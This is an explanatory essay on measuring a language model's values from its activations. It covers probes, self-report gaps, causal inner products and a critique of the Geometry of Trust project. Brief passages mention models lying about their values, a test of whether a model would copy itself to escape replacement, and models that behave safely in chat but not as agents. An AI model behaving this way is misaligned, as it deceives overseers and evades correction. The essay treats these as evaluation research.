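# Can a language model's values be measured from its internal activations?

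## What it means to measure a model's values without asking it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Developers train these networks into assistants that answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. People who rely on an assistant have reason to care whether it tends to favour honesty over politeness, say, or caution over speed. Researchers call such tendencies the model's values, and have mostly measured them by asking the model to answer a questionnaire and scoring its answers.

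Some researchers and developers propose to measure a model's values from the numbers inside the network instead of from its answers. In *Geometry of Trust*, the developer jade-codes describes a small program that measures the geometry of a model's internal activations instead of "asking a model what it believes (which it can lie about)". The method is attractive because anybody with a copy of the model can repeat the calculation, and the same model, text and settings give the same result down to the last byte. But the open questions jade-codes lists include what the readings mean for governance and whether the measured dimensions are sufficient.

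### Activations, directions and probes

While a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. An activation typically holds between 768 and 12,288 numbers, according to a course page from Northeastern University. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. The measurements discussed here mostly use activations from the residual stream. At the end of the network, the *unembedding matrix* turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

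An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which is hard to interpret by eye. So researchers pick a *direction*, another list of the same length, and compute how far the activation extends along it. A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, the direction for truthfulness is the average activation from several true statements minus the average from several similar but false ones.

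Suppose a toy network has activations of only three numbers. Passages that praise fair treatment give an average activation of (3, 1, 2), and similar passages without the praise give (0, 1, −2). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Now take a new passage with activation $h = (2, 7, 1)$, multiply entry by entry and add up:

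$$h \cdot v = 2(0.6) + 7(0) + 1(0.8) = 2.0$$

This is the *projection* of the activation onto the direction. The 7, by far the largest entry, contributes nothing because the two sets of passages did not differ in that entry. The 2.0 has meaning only relative to the projections of the two averages, which are 3.4 for the fair-treatment passages and −1.6 for the others. Their midpoint is 0.9, so the new passage falls on the fair-treatment side.

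A *linear probe* is a slightly more general tool. It is a function $w \cdot h + b$, and researchers fit the weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that its output predicts the labels on a set of labelled examples. A *reading* is the number that a probe or a direction returns for one model on one input.

An accurate reading shows that the activation carries information about fairness, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding $5v$ to the toy activation gives (5, 7, 5) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 7.0. If the model then writes more about fair treatment, the direction has some causal effect on its behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product that the network doesn't use.

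### Concept, preference and held value

Say that a probe for security returns a high reading. Quite different facts could lie behind it.

The model may simply represent a *value concept*, such as security, meaning that its activations distinguish texts about security from other texts. A model trained on a vast body of human writing probably does this for most values people write about, including repugnant ones, because it could hardly continue a tyrant's speech otherwise. Similarly, *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites earlier work in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in a text, not just the model's own.

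A model may also have a preference in a particular context. For example, it might choose a cautious plan over a bold one under a certain set of instructions. A preference that researchers infer from such choices is a *revealed preference*. It may well reverse if the instructions tell the model to play a reckless explorer, because the model then enacts a different *persona*, or character.

A *held value* is a disposition to favour some outcomes over others across many contexts, including different users, wordings and tasks, and in both chat and tool use. This is what most people mean when they ask about a model's values, and establishing one takes the most evidence. A probe that sorts unseen texts about security without error shows only that the model represents the concept. Researchers have to observe the model's choices to establish a preference, and its choices in many different settings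 to establish a held value.

*The Value Space* (2026), a lesson from the *Geometry of Trust* project, limits its measurements to one specific deployed AI, such as a medical adviser or a writing assistant. This limit is sensible because there is no single thing called "AI values", but it leaves open whether the deployed system holds a value or only represents one.

### Deterministic, independent, valid

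People who want to replace asking usually want the new measurement to be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same reading), independent of *self-report* (the model's own statements about its values, preferences or states) and valid (the reading tracks what it is supposed to measure). A measurement can easily have some of these properties without the others, so a calculation that repeats exactly and doesn't rely on the model's statements may still not be valid.

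Projecting a model's activations onto a randomly chosen direction gives perfectly repeatable readings that don't depend on self-report, but they don't measure anything of interest. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about questionnaires, using a scoring rule that always assigns equal probability to every option. In testing terms, this rule has *reliability*, because repeated measurements agree, but no *validity*, because the results carry no information about the model's values.

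A deterministic measure can still depend on what the model says about itself. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own happiness from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the result is still a self-report. A valid measure can also be noisy. If researchers have a model choose between two plans fifty times with random sampling, the number of times it picks each plan will vary a little between batches, but the counts are still direct evidence of what the model chooses. A self-report could in principle be accurate, which would make it valid but not independent.

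The word "independent" is often used too loosely, and it covers claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that nobody asks the model about itself. Researchers can meet this condition by recording activations while the model translates a recipe.

A stronger claim is that the labels don't come from the model's outputs. Probes trained on a model's choices between tasks don't meet this condition, even though nobody asked the model to describe its preferences. The probes in *Don't Ask* are a borderline case because the labels come from an instruction to adopt one mood or its opposite, but the activations come from responses the model wrote under that instruction.

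The strongest claim is that the measurement involves no human interpretation. *Geometry of Trust* is far from meeting that standard. To train a probe, a user labels each token 0 or 1 in a file and gives the result a name such as "harmlessness". The program also has a mode that needs no labels and works from the unembedding matrix alone, but a person still supplies the list of value terms. A measurement can thus be independent in the weakest sense while its advertising suggests the strongest. The remaining human judgement is mostly in the labels, a problem that needs separate treatment.

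### What happens when researchers ask

One reason to measure a model's values without asking it is that it might lie. Another, perhaps more pressing, is that developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves, so a model's self-description may be a product of this training and have little to do with how the model acts.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Earlier tests used personality questionnaires written for humans, so a poor match between answers and behaviour might only have shown that human traits fit language models badly. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers fell into five traits. Contreras then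 collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models to ordinary user prompts. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | A high score means | Self-report vs human ratings | Human vs AI-judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, structures, engages | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
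| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests, cautious | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, offers | .40 | .53 | .31 |

The first two columns of numbers are correlations across the 25 models, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Self-report and human ratings correlate at .09 on average.

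Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this result. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and checked how well the halves agreed, which gave the reliabilities in the last column. A measure's correlation with noisy ratings can reach only about the square root of the ratings' reliability, so even a perfect self-report would have reached at most .55 to .78, depending on the trait. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, and so the highest possible correlation, but its actual correlation was slightly negative. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the one partial success, at 71% of its maximum, though self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

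The questionnaire passed every internal consistency check, and scores from repeated runs correlated at .965 or higher. Like the random direction, it was a very reliable measure with little validity. The study covered only twenty-five models, several from the same developer, and the interval around the verbosity figure runs from −.18 to .70. The correlations also concern how models rank against one another, so they do not directly show whether any single model's self-report is accurate in a given conversation.

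A later comparison, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves had an average correlation of just 0.04 with their behaviour across nine behavioural measures. The correlation rose to 0.24 when models saw the test items and predicted their own behaviour. It was 0.53 when the predictor was the average behaviour of *other* models, which uses no information from the model being tested.

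Questions about values in the ordinary sense are little more reliable. Shen and colleagues asked a range of open models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. They varied the style of the prompt, the order of the options and the option labels, none of which should matter to someone with a settled view. The answers changed considerably, though less in larger models. The same team then wrote everyday scenarios to match the survey questions. In one, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a care home nearby. The correlations between the models' stated values and their ratings of the matching actions were mostly only 0.1 to 0.3. This is a lenient test, because rating a described action is still a way of answering a question.

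Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make this point in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. An agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that feeds it information, gives it memory and turns its outputs into actions. In a questionnaire, the bare model reads a few sentences saying that a successor will replace it tomorrow, then answers whether it would copy itself to escape. An agent in that situation would instead see a stream of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the email concerned it. Nobody would give it two options to choose from. It would act over many steps and respond to what happened, with memory and planning routines that change how the model processes the case. An inference from the answer to the action has to hold despite all these differences.

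Some evidence suggests that a model's good behavior in chat does not always carry over to agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite findings that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out inside an agent scaffold, even when nobody has tried to trick them. In another case, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open, which seems right.

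They also set aside measurements of a model's internals and expect their main objections not to apply there. That may be too generous for some of these measurements. A probe that researchers fit and use only on short, tidy texts has not been tested on the agent's cluttered input either. With activations, researchers don't have to trust the model's prediction about itself, but they still have to generalize from one kind of context to another.

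### What a question does to the state in question

All these comparisons are between a model's answers and its behavior. Martorell and Bianchi compared a model's answers with its activations, and found the further difficulty that asking the question changes the model's internal state.

In one study, researchers ran eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, through 100 ten-turn conversations each and tracked four states with probes: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For the wellbeing probe, a model answered neutral questions twice, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in the two cases, adjusted for how much each coordinate varies. To check the directions, the researchers steered models along each one and had a separate model pick which of two responses better showed the intended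 state. It picked correctly 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. After every conversation turn, the researchers also asked for a rating of the state from 0 to 9, on a side branch so that the question never became part of the conversation.

One reading covered the assistant's response before the question, and another was taken at the token where the answer begins. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, while the reading at the start of the answer explained 13.6%. Over the course of a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the readings before the question fell.

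To isolate the effect of asking, Martorell and Bianchi also took a reading at the same position after the user's real next message. Compared with that, the rating question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, with no mention of feelings, shifted it by the same amount, so the emotional content of the rating question does not explain the shift. Being asked for a number seems to put the network into a different state, and the rating corresponds more closely to that state than to the earlier one.

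The 13.6% may also make the ratings look better than they are. The network is already computing the digit at that token, so the probe may partly pick up the rating itself, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. The ratings also weren't specific to their own probes. A rating followed its own probe more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the *interest* probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Larger models' ratings were no more specific, though the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

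Happiness and focus are not values, and these probes may register only the passing mood that a response expresses. But the same point about method applies to measuring values. If researchers take a reading while a model answers a question about its values, they learn about the model in that particular situation. Even the weakest sense of independence, not asking the model, therefore makes a practical difference to the measurements.

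### What self-report can do

Self-report still has some value, because the ratings do depend on something inside the network. In the same experiments, steering along a probe moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average across the four states. Martorell and Bianchi also cite work by Jack Lindsey in which models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had injected into their activations.

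*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) collects more evidence of this kind. Models that have picked up an unstated rule in training can sometimes put the rule into words. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained to predict it. This may be consistent with *Strangers to Themselves*. Even if a model knows more about itself than another model knows about it, the average behaviour of many models may still predict what it does better than its own account, if models mostly behave alike. Similarity between models also weakens the evidence for introspection. In one test, on judgements about language, it explained most of the advantage that models had in reporting on themselves.

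*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest defence of asking models about their values. It found that self-reports predicted behaviour about as well as human intentions predict human action when a fine-grained questionnaire covered specific behaviour and the behaviour was tested in the same session. A standard personality inventory did about ten times worse under the same conditions. When the self-report and the behaviour test were in separate sessions, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but they predicted honesty calibration almost as well as before. Contreras asked about broad tendencies and put every item in a fresh conversation, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

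Asking a model can evidently reveal a preference in the current context, and for some dispositions it seems to work beyond that context, but it is hard to know which ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes looking for computational structure shared by a model's decision and its report about that decision, because accurate answers alone often fail to establish introspection. This test would give stronger grounds for trusting self-reports, but only researchers with access to the model's internals could run it.

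## How distances and angles between activations are defined

The fairness reading of 2.0 was the ordinary dot product of two lists of numbers, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Using the dot product also determines how length and angle are defined. The usual measure of angle is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors, and 0 for *orthogonal* vectors, which are at right angles. Claims that a model's direction for honesty lies close to its direction for fairness, or that the angles between value directions match a psychological theory, are claims about cosine similarity.

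The dot product is one of many rules for defining distances and angles between activations. These rules, called *inner products*, have the form $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. For the dot product, $M$ is the identity matrix. A different $M$ can stretch some axes and shrink others, which can change the angle between the same two vectors. Unless something about the model favours one $M$, the cosine between two activations depends partly on the researcher's choice.

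### What the predictions leave open

A natural hope is that the model's behaviour settles the matter. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that it doesn't. Their argument concerns the last step of the network. A text $x$ produces a final activation $\lambda(x)$, and each token $y$ has an *unembedding vector* $\gamma(y)$, its row in the unembedding matrix. The token's score, or *logit*, is the dot product of the two, and its probability is

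$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

Now take any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $\beta$. Replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma + \beta$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, the inverse transpose of $A$ applied to $\lambda$. The new logit is

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma+\beta) = \lambda^\top\gamma + \lambda^\top A^{-1}\beta.$$

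The last term doesn't depend on the token, so it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor and cancels. Every prediction stays the same, but the cosines change. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it is also the same for every version.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with unembedding vectors (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), and two texts have final activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activation (1, 1) gives logits of 11, 10 and 9, and so probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The activation (1, −1) gives the same probabilities in reverse order. The ordinary cosine between the two activations is 0. If we divide the second entry of every unembedding vector by 3 and multiply the second entry of every activation by 3, the logits stay the same, but the activations become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine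 becomes −0.8. If we instead multiply the unembedding entries by 3 and divide the activation entries by 3, the logits again stay the same, but the cosine becomes +0.8.

### Concepts as directions

Park and colleagues choose among inner products by starting from what people want directions to mean. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations or word vectors. Researchers have used the phrase for at least three claims: that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel, that a linear probe can read a concept from an activation, and that adding a vector to an activation changes one concept without changing the others.

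Park and colleagues connect these claims by defining a concept through pairs of output words that differ only in that respect. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. English/French and male/female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

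Each concept $W$ then has two vectors. The unembedding vector $\bar\gamma_W$ is the common direction of differences like $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$. It works as a probe because, if the next word must be one of the pair, the log-odds between them are proportional to $\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W$. The activation vector $\bar\lambda_W$ is used for steering. Adding it to $\lambda$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting any separable concept $Z$, so $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0$ and $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0$.

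Unlike a direction built from word pairs, a fitted probe can rely on features that merely correlate with the one it is meant to detect. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it could use maleness as evidence of French.

The hypothesis has exceptions. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reports that days of the week form a circle in activation space and colours form a curved surface. No single direction can represent a circle. Experiments are needed to determine whether values are represented more like male/female or more like days of the week, and the answer probably differs between values.

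### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing $M$ so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They call any such rule a *causal inner product*. To compute one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French barely helps us guess whether it is male or female. This assumption applies only to the word list; in running text, the two can easily go together.

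The derivation is short. Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as an activation has entries, and let the columns of a matrix $G$ be their unembedding directions, each scaled to length one under $M$. Orthogonality then means $G^\top M G = I$, which rearranges to $M^{-1} = GG^\top$. Any unembedding vector is a mixture of these directions, $\gamma = Gc$, where $c$ lists how much of each concept the word contains. By the assumption, those amounts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so their covariance matrix $G^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)G^{-\top}$ is diagonal. If we also choose units in which every concept has variance one, the matrix is the identity. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = GG^\top = M^{-1}$, and

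$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'.$$

Statisticians know this operation as *whitening*: it rescales the word vectors until they vary equally in all directions.

Activations need a different formula. The causal inner product also links the two vectors of a concept, by $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. Solving for $\bar\gamma_W$ and substituting gives

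$$\langle\lambda,\lambda'\rangle = \lambda^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda'.$$

Distances and angles between unembedding vectors use the inverse covariance matrix, while those between activations use the covariance matrix itself. The two matrices are easy to mix up, but one shrinks the directions that the other stretches.

For activations, the inner product $\lambda^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\lambda'$ is the covariance, across all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logits that $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ produce. The cosine is therefore the correlation coefficient between the two lists of logits. $A$ and $\beta$ don't affect it, because they don't change how the logits differ from token to token.

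In the toy vocabulary, distances and angles depend heavily on the choice of matrix. The rows of the unembedding matrix $U$ are the three token vectors. Some people use $U^\top U$ where the derivation calls for $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$. Apart from a constant factor, the two differ because the covariance subtracts the average token vector, here (10, 0), before multiplying.

| Rule for activations | Matrix | Cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
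|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | identity | 0 |
| Uncentred, $U^\top U$ | diagonal, 300 and 2 | 298/302 ≈ 0.99 |
| Centred, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ | diagonal, 0 and 2/3 | −1 |

The two activations rank the tokens in opposite order, so −1 is the sensible answer. The 0.99 comes entirely from the first entry, which adds 10 to every logit and has no effect on any prediction. One can even make it vanish. Adding $\beta = (-10, 0)$ to every unembedding vector changes no probability and turns the uncentred cosine from 0.99 into −1. (Strictly speaking, the centred matrix isn't a full inner product here, because it gives the vector (1, 0) zero length. That is as it should be, since moving an activation along (1, 0) does nothing.)

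### What the derivation assumes

The formula holds if a causal inner product exists and there are thousands of mutually separable concepts to fill the space. Park and colleagues tested the formula's consequences rather than these assumptions, using LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, such as verb forms, male/female and translations between languages. For 26 of the 27, differences between matched words aligned with the concept's direction, estimated from the other pairs, much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but groups of related concepts, such as different verb endings, were visibly less so.

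Two results support the theory. The French/Spanish direction, built only from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male/female direction did not. Adding the male/female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" also made "queen" more likely than "king", which eventually dropped out of the five most likely words.

None of the 27 concepts is a value, though, and it is hard to see how some values could fit the definition, which needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one respect. "Fair" and "unfair" could represent the word *fair*, but a model can treat people unfairly without using either word.

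Park and colleagues also set each concept's variance to one for convenience, and say they have no principle for this choice of units. Fully separable concepts are orthogonal in any units, but the angle between overlapping concepts depends on the choice, just as the angle between two different mixtures of the same ingredients depends on how heavily each ingredient is weighted. Honesty and fairness are surely more like overlapping mixtures than like separable concepts such as king/queen and English/French.

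Everything so far concerns the final activation, just before the unembedding. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work, but researchers who look for values mostly take activations from those layers.

### Geometry of Trust

jade-codes has built a program on the claim that this geometry can measure a model's values. It is a proof of concept, and its main interest here is that it states the claim outright and publishes numbers that count against it.

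The program loads activations and the unembedding matrix $U$ from an open model and computes $\Phi = U^\top U$, which it labels the causal inner product. It then trains a probe on the user's labels. The probe's reading for an activation $h$ is $w^\top\Phi h + b$. The program stores the readings in a record with a fingerprint of the model's weights and signs the record cryptographically. The signature shows which key-holder issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. In the project's plan, jade-codes concludes that if the readings can be recomputed, the geometry "genuinely contains what the attester claims". That conclusion is too strong, because a probe can give the same reading every time without measuring what it is claimed to measure.

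A probe that uses this metric is still an ordinary linear probe, with weights $\Phi w$, because $w^\top\Phi h = (\Phi w)\cdot h$. If $\Phi$ has an inverse, every ordinary probe can be written this way, so the metric doesn't change the set of possible readings. It does change training, because each step moves the effective weights $\Phi w$ along $\Phi^2 h$ instead of $h$. The probe therefore learns fastest along the directions that $U^\top U$ stretches most, and will rely more on them if training stops early.

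$U^\top U$ is the uncentred matrix. The program's label-free mode also applies it directly to value terms, and uses the resulting cosines to flag pairs as contradictory or redundant. But the terms' vectors come from the unembedding matrix, and for such vectors Park and colleagues' derivation gives the *inverse* covariance. Using $U^\top U$ instead therefore further stretches the directions along which words already vary most.

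The result is a collapse. For 13 value terms in a Qwen3.5 model, jade-codes reports 1.1 effective dimensions. The measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{(\sum_i \mu_i)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between the terms. It equals 13 if the terms spread evenly over 13 directions and 1 if they all lie on one line. At 1.1, a single shared direction accounts for about 95% of the total, and the terms are hardly distinguishable. The missing centring and the missing inverse would both push towards this outcome. jade-codes puts it down to the output layer and moves to layer 16, where the figure is 3.16.

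At layer 16 the program switches from $U^\top U$ to the ordinary cosine, on the grounds that $U^\top U$ applies only to the output layer. However, the project's instructions call for training a probe at layer 12 with the unembedding matrix. The better figure therefore comes from the ordinary cosine, the metric the project set out to replace.

jade-codes reports that one shared direction still accounts for 55% of the total, and that the remaining 12 dimensions carry real information for telling values apart. With 55% in one direction, the participation ratio can reach at most roughly 3.1 or 3.2, and only if the rest is spread evenly over the other 12. The ratio is 3.16, so the rest is spread evenly. But thirteen unrelated random vectors with a common component added would give much the same result, so the ratio doesn't show that the 12 dimensions have anything to do with values.

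Another of the project's preliminary results supports the same conclusion. In small models, jade-codes finds that every value term keeps nearly the same vector in the unembedding matrix after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with cosines above 0.99 between the vectors before and after. Instruction tuning changes a model's behavior a great deal, so a measurement that barely changes with it probably reflects vocabulary.

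jade-codes is frank about what remains open. Besides the meaning and coverage of the readings, the list includes who decides which concepts to probe for, who has standing to adjudicate trust, how to calibrate confidence without real labelled data, where to set the thresholds for incoherence, and which layer to use.

### Orthogonality where it should not appear

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives reasons to doubt that the angles are meaningful even when a project uses the whitened form correctly. It critiques Park and colleagues' paper and a follow-up to it. The follow-up extends the method to categories and hierarchies, such as mammals within animals, and finds them orthogonal in the predicted pattern.

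The critics ran the follow-up's own code on word lists that ought to give different results. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Five nonsense categories, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same pattern as the animal categories. The animal categories also still showed the pattern after the critics replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers.

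Whitening spreads the token vectors out as evenly as it can. If activations had at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all tokens exactly orthogonal, and any classification of them, however arbitrary, would satisfy the predicted relations. Real vocabularies have more tokens than activations have entries. But in $d$ dimensions the cosine of two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.016 for activations of 4,096 numbers. We should therefore expect arbitrary directions to be nearly orthogonal, so observing near-orthogonality is not much evidence of anything.

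I think the critique successfully challenges the use of orthogonality as evidence, but much of the original paper still holds. Random directions would not have separated French from Spanish passages, turned "king" into "queen", or produced blocks of related concepts. The joy and sadness result is also open to dispute. The original definition treats sad/joyful as one concept with two ends, so the opposites lie on one axis by construction. They look unrelated only when "joy" and "sadness" are treated as separate categories. Words for opposite emotions also share a topic and a grammar, which makes their vectors more similar.

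Whitening makes most terms look unrelated, and $U^\top U$ makes most terms look alike. A cosine between two value terms therefore means little in either geometry until someone compares it with the cosines between arbitrary terms in the same geometry.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran roughly this kind of control in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. To carry a concept's direction from one language to another, they whitened each language's vectors and then aligned them. For the control, they used fake covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, which whiten just as strongly along meaningless directions. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real geometry beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time and the fake one 51.0%. These results give no evidence that the specific directions helped.

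This result is weaker evidence against Park and colleagues than it looks. The vectors came from activations. For activations, the derivation gives the covariance, but the alignment formula uses the inverse square root of the covariance. The matrix was also uncentred. The test therefore showed a common variant of the causal geometry failing at a task that Park and colleagues never claimed to solve.

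### Directions that barely move the scores

Acharya and colleagues also found that concept vectors lie largely along directions where the unembedding vectors vary least. They ranked the directions of the space from most to least variance among the unembedding vectors, then went down the list until they had covered half of a concept vector's squared length. For concept vectors from final-layer activations, the directions covered by that point accounted for 93% of the total variance, compared with 76% for random vectors, on average over 17 models. Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no gap, but the general pattern also appeared with fitted probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many rarely active parts. Differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly along the directions of greatest variance.

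Park and colleagues' equation $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ would predict at least the direction of that contrast, because the inverse covariance magnifies low-variance components. But the contrast is a problem for anyone who measures activations with $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ or $U^\top U$, since both give those components very little weight.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether such directions matter to what a model does, using ten open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu divided the directions of the final activation into twenty bands, ordered by how much the unembedding amplifies them. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu then replaced the activation's component in the least amplified band with its average value and compared the effect with that of random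 changes of the same length.

The bottom-band changes necessarily moved the logits less than the random changes did. But in every model, they changed the predicted probabilities and the model's error on the actual next token several times as much as the random changes did, on average. Relative to how much the logits moved, the effect was within about a factor of two of that of random changes over most of the spectrum, but rose sharply in the last few bands.

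In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" are both likely after "She poured the milk into the". Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it. The distance between two sets of logits weights every pair of tokens equally, even though nearly all pairs consist of implausible next tokens. The prediction depends on the few plausible tokens, which tend to differ along directions where the logits vary little overall.

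Apart from a constant factor and the weights of the final normalization step, Xu's logit distance is the squared length of a change under $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, so the result is directly relevant to the causal geometry for activations. $U^\top U$ weights directions by their influence on the logits. jade-codes recommends it as a way to weight them by their influence on the model's output distribution, but the two kinds of influence differ at the bottom of the spectrum.

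The effect varies a lot around its average. The bottom-band change altered the prediction more than its random counterparts in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra error. Presumably, many texts have no point where two next words are almost equally likely, so a small change can't switch which one the model favors. But whether a model complies or refuses can depend on which of two almost equally likely words it opens with, so these cases may matter most to someone studying its values.

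A better yardstick is available in principle. For a small change $\delta$ to the final activation, the shift in the prediction is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\gamma)\,\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p$ weights each token by the probability the model gives it in that context. This measure, too, is immune to $A$ and $\beta$, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the special case in which all tokens are equally likely. The price is that the probabilities differ from text to text, and the geometry with them. Two value directions could then be close together after one prompt and far apart after another, and there would be no single angle to report.

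### Middle layers and individual neurons

None of this yet gives an inner product for the middle layers. The ordinary inner product is slightly better justified there than the opening argument suggests, because transformers normalize the residual stream before each block uses it, usually by dividing by a length computed from the ordinary sum of squares. Stretching the coordinates arbitrarily would disrupt that step, but rotating them need not, and rotations preserve ordinary cosines. Ordinary length therefore has a special role in the architecture, although this doesn't show that ordinary angles track meaning.

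One could instead use the output geometry to define an inner product at earlier layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe and refine the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes at a given layer affect the end of the network and averages over many texts to get one linear map $J$ per layer. With this map, $u^\top J^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)J\,v$ would be a reasonable inner product for middle-layer activations. It would still give implausible tokens the same weight as plausible ones. It would also rely on an average over contexts, and the refinement mostly discards groups of activations that the average reads out poorly.

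A more radical approach is to stop looking for a metric and find coordinates that the network itself uses. The obvious candidates are its *neurons*, the hidden units in the blocks that alternate with attention. Each neuron computes one number, its activation strength, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. For years most researchers thought neurons were too muddled to interpret, because a single neuron fires on many apparently unrelated inputs. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing"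 and on how far one counts weak activations.

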